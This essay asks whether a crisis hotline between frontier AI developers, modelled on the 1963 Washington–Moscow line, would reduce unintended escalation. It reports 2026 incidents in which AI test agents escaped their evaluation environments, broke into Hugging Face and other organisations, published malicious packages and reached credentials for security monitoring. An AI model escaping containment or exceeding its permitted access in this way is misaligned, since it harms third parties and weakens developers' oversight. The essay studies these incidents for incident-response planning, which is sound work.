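# Would a Crisis Hotline Between Frontier AI Developers Reduce Unintended Escalation?

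## How the Washington–Moscow hotline came about and how it worked

A hotline is a standing, direct channel between named parties, who staff it at all hours and reserve it for emergencies. The best-known example links Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, so their leaders could reach each other quickly if an accident or misunderstanding threatened to start a nuclear war.

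A similar line might help frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It would address unintended escalation, in which an accident or a misreading sets off a chain of reactions that leaves the parties in a more dangerous position than any of them wanted. Where that chain would end is less obvious for companies than it was for the superpowers, who could easily picture a nuclear war. The comparison with 1963 is useful only if the original line solved a problem that the companies share.

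### How long a message took in October 1962

In October 1962 American U-2 reconnaissance planes found Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island, which he called a quarantine, while his staff drew up plans for air strikes and an invasion. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent him a long private letter proposing that Soviet ships carry no more arms to Cuba and that the United States promise not to invade. He wrote that Soviet military specialists would then no longer be needed on the island.

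The letter went through ordinary diplomatic channels. A messenger took the Russian text to the US embassy in Moscow, where staff translated it. They cabled the English version in four sections to the State Department, which passed it on to the White House. The times come from the telegram's heading, preserved with the text of Khrushchev's letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), and from Chang and Kornbluh's hour-by-hour chronology in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1998). Washington was still on summer time, seven hours behind Moscow.

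| Step | Moscow time | Washington time | Time since delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger delivers the letter to the US embassy | 4:43 pm | 9:43 am | – |
| Time on the embassy's telegram | 7:00 pm | 12 noon | 2 h 17 min |
| First section reaches the State Department | 1:00 am | 6:00 pm | 8 h 17 min |
| Last section reaches the State Department | 4:00 am | 9:00 pm | 11 h 17 min |
| State Department passes the text to the White House | 4:15 am | 9:15 pm | 11 h 32 min |

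Popular accounts usually put the delay at twelve hours or, as in Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013), more than twelve. According to the documents, it was about eleven and a half, so twelve is close enough. The difference probably comes from a mistake about summer time, since Chang and Kornbluh, who write of "some twelve hours", also seem to place a Moscow broadcast from the next day an hour too early.

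The retellings are less reliable on where the time went. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, an online history of the equipment, attributes the twelve hours to the Americans receiving, decoding, translating and interpreting the letter. But the embassy in Moscow translated the letter before sending it, and had at least part of the English text ready by 7 pm. A larger share of the delay, six hours, fell between the time on the telegram and the arrival of its first section, and three more hours passed before the last section arrived. It is unclear how those nine hours divide between enciphering, waiting for a circuit and transmission.

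Kennedy's advisers met at 10 pm to study the letter and asked two specialists on the Soviet Union to analyse it further. They had not answered it when, at 5 pm Moscow time the next day (10 am in Washington), Radio Moscow began to broadcast a new message from Khrushchev, which added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. The full text came off a White House teleprinter at 11:03 am, relayed by the American service that monitored foreign radio. The public broadcast had reached Washington in about an hour, while the secret letter had taken most of a day and an evening.

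Radio was fast, but anyone could hear it. Kennedy was willing to take the missiles out of Turkey but did not want his NATO allies to see him trade them away. His brother Robert, the attorney general, therefore had to give that assurance orally to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Chang and Kornbluh, the small group that approved it did not tell even the president's other crisis advisers.

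John Scali, an ABC News correspondent who was carrying messages for the State Department, asked Aleksandr Fomin, the head of the KGB's Washington station, why the terms had changed overnight. Fomin blamed "poor communications". He said Khrushchev had drafted the broadcast before Fomin's report of a favourable American reaction reached Moscow. His account is weak evidence, because Soviet sources have since indicated that Moscow never authorised the settlement he had floated. But the Americans could not know that at the time, and they had been reading Khrushchev's private letter in the light of what Fomin told them.

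Around noon on October 27, 1962, a Soviet missile battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Soviet commanders on the island had decided to fire on their own, but Kennedy's advisers assumed that the Kremlin had given the order and meant to escalate. Washington had no quick way to ask Moscow about it.

Kennedy's reply responded to Khrushchev's private letter and did not address the Turkish missiles. It went out at 8:05 pm, almost 23 hours after the letter had reached the White House, and his staff gave it to the press at the same time to avoid further delay. Khrushchev also replied publicly, accepting over Radio Moscow on 28 October. The official English text, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, is a transmission by TASS, the Soviet news agency. Kennedy wrote in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman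 Khrushchev* (1962) that he was answering the broadcast because the official text had not yet reached him.

Slow channels left the Americans guessing which of Khrushchev's two contradictory messages counted and who had ordered the attack on the plane, while their generals were proposing to bomb Cuba within two days. Delay was only part of the problem, though, because a faster link would have delivered the messages sooner without resolving the contradiction.

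### From proposal to agreement

The idea of a direct line predated the crisis. In 1954 Moscow proposed a set of safeguards against surprise attack, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Popular histories often trace the idea of the hotline to this proposal, but *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) dates the first proposals for a direct link, which were unsuccessful, to 1958. In 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter to both leaders asking whether the world must be lost for want of a telephone call. Soldiers and diplomats in Washington reportedly objected to the thought of a president talking to the Russians behind their backs, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history of the line.

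By the summer of 1962, the American and Soviet plans for general disarmament both included better communication between heads of government. The Soviet Union would not agree to this measure separately from the rest of its programme, so the two governments did not act on it.

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States took the idea out of the package. On 12 December 1962 it submitted a working paper, "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication", to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva. The paper proposed several measures that governments could adopt separately or together, including a direct link between capitals. As Miller summarises the reasoning, one side can easily see provocation where none was intended, or mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate move. In a crisis it has little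 time to check and may respond quickly and out of all proportion, which gives the other side something real to react to. A fast and reliable channel would let the government that had the accident explain it before anyone acted on the misreading.

The Soviet Union accepted the proposal on 5 April 1963, which surprised officials in Washington. In a speech at American University on 10 June, Kennedy said the line would help both sides avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions". Ten days later, Charles Stelle for the United States and Semyon Tsarapkin for the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva. It was the two powers' first bilateral arms control agreement. In its announcement, the White House (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

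Some strategists wanted the line to do more than prevent accidents. Miller cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who had argued that enemies would still need to talk after a war began, first to agree on limits and then to stop it. Schelling also thought that the agreement did some good before anyone sent a message, because each government had shown the other that it took the need for quick contact seriously. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure, a step that rivals take, often voluntarily, to lower the risk of misreading each other.

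### What each side promised

The memorandum is three short paragraphs long. The two governments agreed to establish the link "as soon as technically feasible", for use in an emergency. Each took responsibility for the arrangements on its own territory and promised to keep the line working continuously and to deliver any messages from the other's head of government promptly to its own.

They promised nothing else. Neither government promised to use the line, answer a message, or tell the truth on it. They also did not define an emergency. The Americans had written in their working paper that it was neither necessary nor desirable to specify every situation in advance. The agreement required little, which may be one reason two governments that had failed for years to agree on anything larger could agree on this within weeks of the Soviet acceptance.

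The annex is longer and almost entirely technical. Messages travelled over a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Operators coordinated their work over a radio circuit by way of Tangier, and they had to be able to switch messages to it promptly if the cable failed. A bulldozer driver near Copenhagen once cut the cable by accident, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

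The Soviet Union paid for the stretch of the route from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the stretch from Washington to London, and they split the cost of the stretch between London and Helsinki. Each country paid for its own transmissions on the radio circuit.

### Teleprinters, key tapes and the people in the room

Each end used teleprinters, typewriters that send what the operator types over a wire and print the messages that arrive. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each terminal needed machines for both alphabets, and the two governments exchanged equipment free of charge. Four sets of Latin-alphabet teleprinters went to Moscow in July 1963, and four Cyrillic sets arrived in Washington in August. Each side translated the messages it received, so it always had the sender's exact words, could check them again when a phrase looked odd, and did not depend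 on a translator working for the other side.

Neither government would show the other how it enciphered its own traffic, so the hotline used a Norwegian machine, the ETCRRM II, which anyone could buy for about $1,000. It encrypted each message with a one-time tape, a paper tape of random characters as long as the message. In binary terms, the machine compares each digit of the message with the corresponding digit of the tape and sends 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If the message contains 10110 and the tape 01101, the machine sends 11011. The receiving machine has an identical tape and repeats the comparison, which turns 11011 back into 10110. An eavesdropper learns only the length of the message, because for every possible message of that length, some tape would have produced the intercepted text. The method is unbreakable as long as the tapes are truly random, kept secret and never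 reused.

Each government made the key tapes that encrypted the messages it sent, and its embassy in the other capital delivered the matching copies to the terminal there. So neither government had to reveal a national cipher or rely on the other's random keys to protect its own messages.

The line opened on 30 August 1963. Washington sent the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, which uses every letter of the English alphabet, and then the numerals. Moscow replied with a poetic description of the setting sun.

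The main American terminal was in the National Military Command Center, in the basement of the Pentagon. Six teams of two worked there in eight-hour shifts, each under an officer who served as the president's translator. They normally answered to the centre's commander, but when a real message came in they locked the doors and answered to the president alone. The Soviet staff were civilians, and their location is still uncertain. Some accounts put them in the Kremlin, but Leonid Brezhnev, a later Soviet leader, told American journalists that the terminal was in the Communist Party's headquarters.

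For nearly four years, the American end of the hotline stopped at the Pentagon, although the United States had promised "prompt delivery" of messages to its head of government. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had supposed that the line ran to the White House, two miles away. He learned otherwise when the first Soviet message arrived, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. He ordered a hurried connection, and the White House later got a terminal of its own.

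With the hotline, Khrushchev's 1962 letter would probably have taken two or three hours to receive and translate, instead of eleven and a half. The letter ran to about 3,000 words. The teletype link used before fax machines came in printed 66 words a minute, so the letter would have taken about three quarters of an hour to print in Washington. Translation would have taken longer, but the translators could have started on the first page while the rest was still arriving. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* gives a transmission time of a few minutes, which would be right for a short message.

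### Why not a telephone?

The Washington–Moscow hotline used telex, which was already old-fashioned in 1963, according to *Ukraine war*, an article by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The line never had a red telephone. Films did much to create the idea that it did, especially Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which the American president phones his Soviet counterpart to explain that a bomber wing is on its way. The Jimmy Carter Library in Atlanta exhibits a red telephone with a placard that connects it to the hotline, but the placard is wrong, according to Crypto Museum.

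The two governments chose text over speech partly because leaders on a telephone would have depended on an interpreter working at speed, with no chance to check a doubtful word. A telephone call also demands some sort of answer on the spot. The person who receives a text can read it twice, show it to advisers and think before replying, and both sides have a record of what they said. Secure calls were also impractical, because in the 1960s nobody could encrypt speech well enough for heads of government, and the better methods of the 1970s were national secrets that neither side could hand over.

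The last of these reasons no longer applies, but the two governments still use text on the hotline itself. Since 1990 their presidents have been able to talk over a separate voice link, which normally carries diplomatic and scheduled calls. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin held a video conference over the bilateral network in December 2021.

The equipment that carries the hotline's messages has changed several times. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, which came into service in January 1978. They then gave up the radio circuit and kept the cable as a reserve. New teleprinters and cipher machines followed in 1980. Fax machines, which could send maps and handwriting, ran alongside the teleprinters from the mid-1980s and replaced them in 1988. Mikhail Gorbachev used the fax link in 1986 to send Ronald Reagan a thirteen-page handwritten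 letter. Since 2008 the hotline has been a dedicated computer network, with e-mail for official messages and a chat channel for the operators.

### What might carry over to companies

Much of this engineering solved problems that AI developers do not have. The head of one company can reach the head of another by phone or e-mail in seconds, and ordinary messaging apps provide good encryption for free. If a warning between two companies took eleven hours to reach someone who could act on it, the delay would be a human failure: nobody was on duty, the companies had not agreed on an address, or the engineer who received the message could not tell whether it was genuine or whom to wake. The 1963 arrangement's round-the-clock shifts and its duty to deliver messages to the head of government are directly relevant to such failures. So is its use of written messages, although company lawyers may see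 a written record as a drawback.

No equipment can remove another difference, which is that AI developers sell similar products to the same customers and hire away each other's engineers, while the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, did neither. A company that admits to a rival that its model has misbehaved may give that rival a commercial opening, a risk neither government took when it explained a ship movement or an accident. Which features of the Washington–Moscow line would carry over to companies that compete for customers, staff and technical lead?

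## What a hotline between AI developers would have to prevent

In 1962, the Americans worried that a chain of misreading and reaction could lead to war. AI developers cannot go to war with each other, but a similar chain between them might end with a criminal complaint against a company that meant no harm, two companies releasing models they have barely tested, or governments treating a commercial dispute as a threat to national security.

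At least three kinds of event could start an unintended escalation. A developer's AI agent might break into another organisation's systems, and the victim might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A developer might overestimate a rival's progress and cut its own safety testing to keep up. Or a developer might suspect that someone has stolen or copied its model, and retaliate or call in the government. Break-ins are by far the best documented of the three, because several came to light in 2026.

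### An AI agent breaks into someone else's systems

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

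OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face noticed it within days, shut the intruder out and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Its staff could see that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but they did not know which model powered the system or who was behind it.

The two companies then made contact without either of them learning anything. On 17 July OpenAI approached Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's security staff to odd activity in their own research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled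 two of them while dealing with its own intruder, and its investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks this out as his favourite detail: OpenAI discovered that it was the attacker by asking the victim for help. (He puts the customer enquiry on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does.)

OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

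| | OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Anthropic's models and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | April onwards |
| First alert, or start of the review | 19 July | 23 July |
| Developer identifies its own models as the source | 20 July | 24 July |
| Developer tells the victim | 20 July | 27 July (one not yet reached by 30 July) |
| Developer tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |

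A hotline would have done little to speed up OpenAI's warning to Hugging Face. The conversation about the credentials took place nine days after the break-in began, but the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened came only after eight days. Once its staff understood what they had found, they told Hugging Face the same day. A hotline might have saved Anthropic more time. Anthropic notified the victims three days after finding the cases. Those days included a weekend, when a list of people on duty at other organisations would have been useful.

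It would have helped most if Hugging Face could have asked every large developer at once whether the agents were theirs. Its staff detected the intrusion early in the week of 13 July, so OpenAI would have received the question five to seven days before the two companies found the answer by chance. OpenAI would still have had to search its test records, but a server name or a stolen password would have narrowed the search. The two companies were in touch on 17 July anyway, so the lack of a channel was hardly the obstacle. Neither seems to have considered that the attack might have come from a developer's own tests.

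Hugging Face had another reason to call. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had since brought Hugging Face into its programme for trusted security users. With a direct contact at OpenAI, Hugging Face could probably have arranged that a week earlier.

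OpenAI also had earlier signs of trouble that did not reach the right people, or did not alarm them. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, the on-call staff looked into suspicious activity by the test agents and advised that there was no need to stop the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring it uses now would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A hotline could have delivered a warning before the break-in, but only with that monitoring in place, because OpenAI would otherwise have had nothing to send.

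Such an alert has to arrive within hours, preferably within one. By Willison's account, the agents went from a first foothold to control of several of Hugging Face's server clusters in less than 13 hours. In one of the Anthropic cases, Claude published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. That would also be a sensible time to warn a possible victim.

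The first recipient should be the security engineer on duty, who needs to know which systems the agents have entered and when, which passwords to cancel, and whether the agents have stopped. Someone senior enough to speak for the company also has to hear it before the victim accuses anybody. The message should not travel over either company's ordinary systems, because the agents may have access to them. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own network, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

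A hotline that connected only the frontier developers would not have reached Hugging Face or any other victim that the companies have named or described, because none of them is a frontier developer.

The developers might still have benefited from warning each other. They were learning about these incidents from the news, and Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were publicly demanding more details from OpenAI, presumably because they had not got them in private. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also broken into an outside organisation during testing. Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* reports that Irregular, the firm whose test environment Anthropic had used, told Reuters this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". If Meta's break-in happened after 24 July, a call from Anthropic that day might have prevented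 it. If it happened in the spring, as Anthropic's earliest did, a call would only have revealed it sooner.

A developer may also keep quiet about an incident. Huxiu's *三巨头罕见停战，人类距离AI失控还有多远* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, reports that in May OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with more than 2,000 malicious uploads in two days. RubyGems suspended new sign-ups for four days. By this account, OpenAI did not notify those affected, and outside researchers made public what had happened four months later. The commentary is a secondary source and may be wrong. If it is right, a hotline would have helped only if OpenAI had known in May what its agents were doing and had been willing to call.

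None of these break-ins escalated very far. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But two days after Meta's disclosure, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg listing concerns about Meta's safeguards. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports that members of Congress were demanding urgent action over the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

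OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, which does not compete with OpenAI to build the most capable models. The outcome might have been worse if the agents had done the same to a rival frontier developer. The rival would have had good reason to suspect espionage, and its suspicion would have grown each day it went without an explanation.

### A developer misreads a rival's progress

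Suppose two companies each plan twelve weeks of safety tests for their next model. The first hears, wrongly, that the second will release in six weeks, and shortens its own tests to five. The second learns of the new date and cuts its tests to four. Both companies then release their models with less than half the planned testing. By acting on a false rumour, the first company has caused the second to release early.

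It is hard to say how often anything like this happens, because a company that cuts its testing has little reason to explain why. The general worry is fairly common in the industry. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the companies' chief executives, both urged caution amid fears that developers were racing ahead while safety measures lagged.

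OpenAI's first announcement about the Hugging Face break-in, in July, could have caused this kind of misreading. OpenAI attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and a competitor could easily have concluded that OpenAI would soon release a stronger product. A week later, OpenAI added that the pre-release model was an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. There is no sign that any rival changed its plans in the meantime, though a week is long enough to move a launch date.

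The message needed here is a reassurance, such as "we are not about to release this model". It has to reach whoever sets the rival's release date, usually the chief executive, before that person decides to shorten the tests. The sender has days, perhaps weeks, to deliver it, and so hardly needs a channel that is staffed around the clock.

A public statement is often enough, and it reaches every competitor at once. In August, for example, OpenAI announced that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late and expensive stage of training, remained on hold while it checked its safeguards. A private line would make more sense when a company wants to correct a rumour without telling customers and investors about its plans. The larger difficulty is that the rival has to believe the message, and a company that really was about to release a model might send the same one.

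### A developer suspects theft or copying

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. OpenAI's executives told staff at a meeting that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, according to CryptoSlate, which drew on a *New York Times* report. Some employees were uneasy about this. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, pointed out that a state such as China could just as easily have got in.

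The executives based their response on a guess about who was responsible. If they had guessed that the hacker worked for China, they would presumably have gone to the FBI, and a theft of design notes could have become a dispute between governments. If they had suspected a competitor, they might have sued it or cut off its access to their products. Either guess could have been wrong. Suspected copying is even harder to judge, because a company can train its own model on the answers of another company's model without breaking into anything, and two models may also resemble each other for innocent reasons.

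Before acting on such a suspicion, a company could present the evidence to the suspected rival's head of security and ask for an explanation. It would have to do so within days, before complaining to the authorities, because a private explanation may not resolve the matter after that. When OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in, The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, even though Hugging Face's chief executive accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm.

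If a developer asks a rival whether it stole its designs, an innocent rival could clear things up in an afternoon, but a guilty one would learn that it is suspected and could destroy the evidence. A developer that cannot tell whether the rival is guilty may prefer to say nothing and let investigators work, and often that will be the right choice. It could more safely warn other developers that someone is stealing designs, since they may also be targets.

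### What the existing channels cover

The main channel between these companies today is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. As set out in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
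- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them
- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously

The agreement also limits what a member may do with information it receives. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. Members may use the information to improve their threat detection, safeguards, monitoring, model evaluations and internal safety rules. They may also use it to develop models more safely, do safety research, look for weaknesses in their own systems and strengthen their incident response plans. The last of these covers working out procedures in advance, not dealing with an incident that has already begun.

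The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have used the agreement to exchange information including collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols.

Some hotline messages would fit the agreement. A warning that someone is trying to steal model designs is plainly about a threat, and an alert about a runaway agent could count as news of a dangerous capability. But the Forum does not describe anyone who must be on call to receive such messages, or a deadline for acting on them. A reassurance about release dates falls outside all three categories, and asking a member whether it has copied your model probably does too. Neither Hugging Face nor any Chinese developer is a member, so some of the most likely victims and suspects could not take part.

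In the same May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in all directions that doesn't depend on a particular event. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined kind of event, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is containing and repairing an incident in real time. The Forum insists on the distinction because a company that fears its informal remarks will count as a formal report will stop making them.

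An emergency line belongs under incident response, the area where the Forum offers the least. The Forum expects the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams to lead, with help from outside lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies. It does not mention rival developers as a source of help. It includes "affected parties" among the participants and advises companies to build relationships with relevant outsiders before they need them, but it describes no common channel for reaching them.

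No public document appears to describe an emergency line between frontier developers. In February the Frontier Model Forum wrote about building "other trusted channels" as needed, but did not mention emergencies. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reported that OpenAI and more than 130 other companies called in August 2026 for a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats, but this call did not set up a staffed line. The closest match in name is a pair of hotlines that Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) described in September, but these let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents.

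### An idea first meant for governments

The proposal goes back at least to 2023, when OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, listing crisis hotlines first and incident sharing second. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, who were not speaking for their employers.

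The participants had in mind hotlines between competing states during political crises, but their reasoning also applies to companies. When AI systems take part in decisions, outsiders find it harder to tell whether a person ordered an action or a machine made a mistake, and a hotline lets them ask who or what was responsible. Hugging Face's staff needed that answer three years later. However, the participants deliberately left out cyber risks, which they thought deserved a separate forum, so they did not consider one company's model breaking into another company.

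Shoker and colleagues discussed incident sharing between the companies themselves. The simplest version could be an informal meeting between laboratories, and a more ambitious one would resemble the computer emergency response teams that many countries run. The participants could not settle what would count as an incident or what would give a company an incentive to report one accurately.

One of their historical examples is a reason to expect less from any new hotline. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a military aircraft, killing 290 people. The commander of another American ship nearby, the *Sides*, had correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but he said nothing because he trusted the *Vincennes*'s more advanced identification system over his own judgement. An engineer with a tentative suspicion about a rival's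 agents might hesitate to use a hotline for much the same reason.

*OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Just Signalled Who Really Sets AI's Rules* (2026), from the business newsletter The Business Index, reports that by mid-September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been talking by phone about safety for weeks. The newsletter is not a strong source, but if that is true, the companies' leaders can probably reassure each other about a release date whenever they like. Warning a victim is harder. The break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and the person who most needed to hear about it was a security engineer at a company outside those calls.

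## Keeping routine messages off the line

A company that pays staff to monitor a hotline around the clock will be tempted to use it for more than emergencies. It could send its rivals newly discovered jailbreaks, propose a meeting, or complain that one of them has hired away another engineer. These messages are routine traffic, meaning they have real content but could go through ordinary channels without harm. The United States and the Soviet Union meant to keep routine traffic off their hotline. Developers should do the same only if routine messages would make people miss an alert, and if a rarely used line would still work in an emergency.

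### The rule and its reasons

In their working paper of December 1962, in a passage that FAS reproduces, the Americans proposed that the link should "as a general matter, be reserved for emergency use". Their example was a military crisis that seemed to threaten one of the two countries directly and was moving too fast for normal consultation. A message therefore qualified only if it concerned something both dangerous and fast-moving, which excluded the arms race because it moved slowly enough for ambassadors to handle.

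Their next sentence is: "Effectiveness of the link would not be degraded through use for other matters." It comes straight after a proposal to reserve the link for emergencies, so it almost certainly means that this rule would keep other uses from making the link less effective. Read on its own, the sentence could mean that other uses would do no harm.

The passage doesn't explain how those uses would degrade it. The Americans may have been thinking of congestion. A letter as long as Khrushchev's would have tied up a teleprinter for most of an hour, so an urgent message would have had to wait or interrupt it. Modern networks have removed that problem.

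Another reason, given by later writers, is that leaders take the line more seriously because they use it so rarely. Simon and Simon (2024), in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, call the hotline an "island of trust" between governments that otherwise distrusted each other, and they count emergency-only use among the customs that preserved that trust. Their interpretation may be right, but it came six decades later, and neither the 1962 passage nor the memorandum that the two governments signed in 1963 mentions credibility.

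There is better evidence that hotline messages got attention. *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, a secret paper the Pentagon wrote for the White House in about 1977, advised using diplomatic channels when time was not a factor. It reported from experience that a hotline message would get the immediate attention of the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. He might still have thought the message was a lie. Disbelief would hardly matter for some messages between developers. A company told "our system is inside your network" can check its own logs, so the sender mainly needs somebody to read the message at once.

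### Did Moscow object in 1977?

The usual example of what goes wrong when a leader breaks the rule is President Jimmy Carter's reply to a letter from Brezhnev. On 25 February 1977, five weeks after Carter took office, Brezhnev wrote to him angrily about arms control through ordinary diplomatic channels. Carter answered over the hotline on 4 March.

Nothing in President Carter's answer to Brezhnev was urgent. In *Letter, President Carter to Secretary Brezhnev* (1977), Carter regretted Brezhnev's sharp tone and listed ten subjects on which the two countries might agree quickly, including ceilings on missile launchers, limits on civil defence and the demilitarisation of the Indian Ocean. The next morning his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told Ambassador Dobrynin that the letter had gone to Moscow overnight "over a direct line" so that it would arrive during the day.

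According to Simon and Simon, this shocked the Soviet government, which asked Carter privately and indirectly not to use the line that way again. They cite a *New York Times* article from 1988, eleven years after the event, as evidence of the request, and quote a 2003 book about the White House Situation Room as evidence of the disapproval.

The documents from March 1977 contain no such complaint. In the published part of his note on the meeting with Brzezinski, Dobrynin objected to what Carter had written but did not comment on how Carter had sent it. In his reply, *Letter, Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter* (1977), Brezhnev argues at length about cruise missiles and defends the tone of his earlier letter, but does not mention the hotline. Dobrynin delivered the reply by hand to the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance. Simon and Simon take the choice of the ordinary channel as a tacit rebuke,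 but it could just as well have been habit, since Brezhnev had sent his February letter that way too. The story is plausible, because a private and indirect request would not appear in a formal letter, but it is not documented well enough to prove much.

Carter started five more exchanges on the line before he left office. Simon and Simon, who compiled the dates, judge that none of his six exchanges concerned a real emergency between the superpowers.

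| Subject | Carter's first message | Brezhnev's reply on the hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | 4 March 1977 | None (he replied by letter) |
| Civil war in Lebanon | 5 October 1978 | 6 October |
| Chinese attack on Vietnam | 17 February 1979 | 18 February |
| Soviet brigade in Cuba | 25 September 1979 | 27 September |
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | 29 December 1979 | 29 December |
| Unrest in Poland | 3 December 1980 | None |

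Carter's letter does not seem to have taught Moscow to ignore the line. Brezhnev answered the next four messages within two days, and the one about Afghanistan on the same day. Simon and Simon attribute his silence over Poland mainly to Carter's recent loss in the presidential election.

The tone did get worse. The exchange about Lebanon was cordial, but a year later Brezhnev told the Politburo that Carter had "once again" appealed over the hotline about a story the Americans had invented. Over Afghanistan, both men were openly hostile. Simon and Simon conclude that the line stops working as an island of trust when leaders use it outside emergencies. But relations were already deteriorating in 1979, and the leaders were arguing about the causes, so they would probably have been just as rude in ordinary letters.

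Carter's letter did more obvious harm as a precedent. In December 1980 Brzezinski wanted to use the hotline to deter a Soviet invasion of Poland, and argued that "we had used the hotline before in non-crisis situations". He could also have argued that this was a crisis, since American intelligence thought an intervention increasingly likely, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode. Because the two governments had never defined an emergency, a sender could nearly always find an argument for using the line.

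### How routine messages bury an alert

Suppose a message arrives at night, and the person on duty has to guess whether it is a real emergency before reading it closely. Let e be the number of real emergencies in a year, and r the number of other messages that look the same on arrival. The chance that any one message is a real emergency is then

P = e / (e + r)

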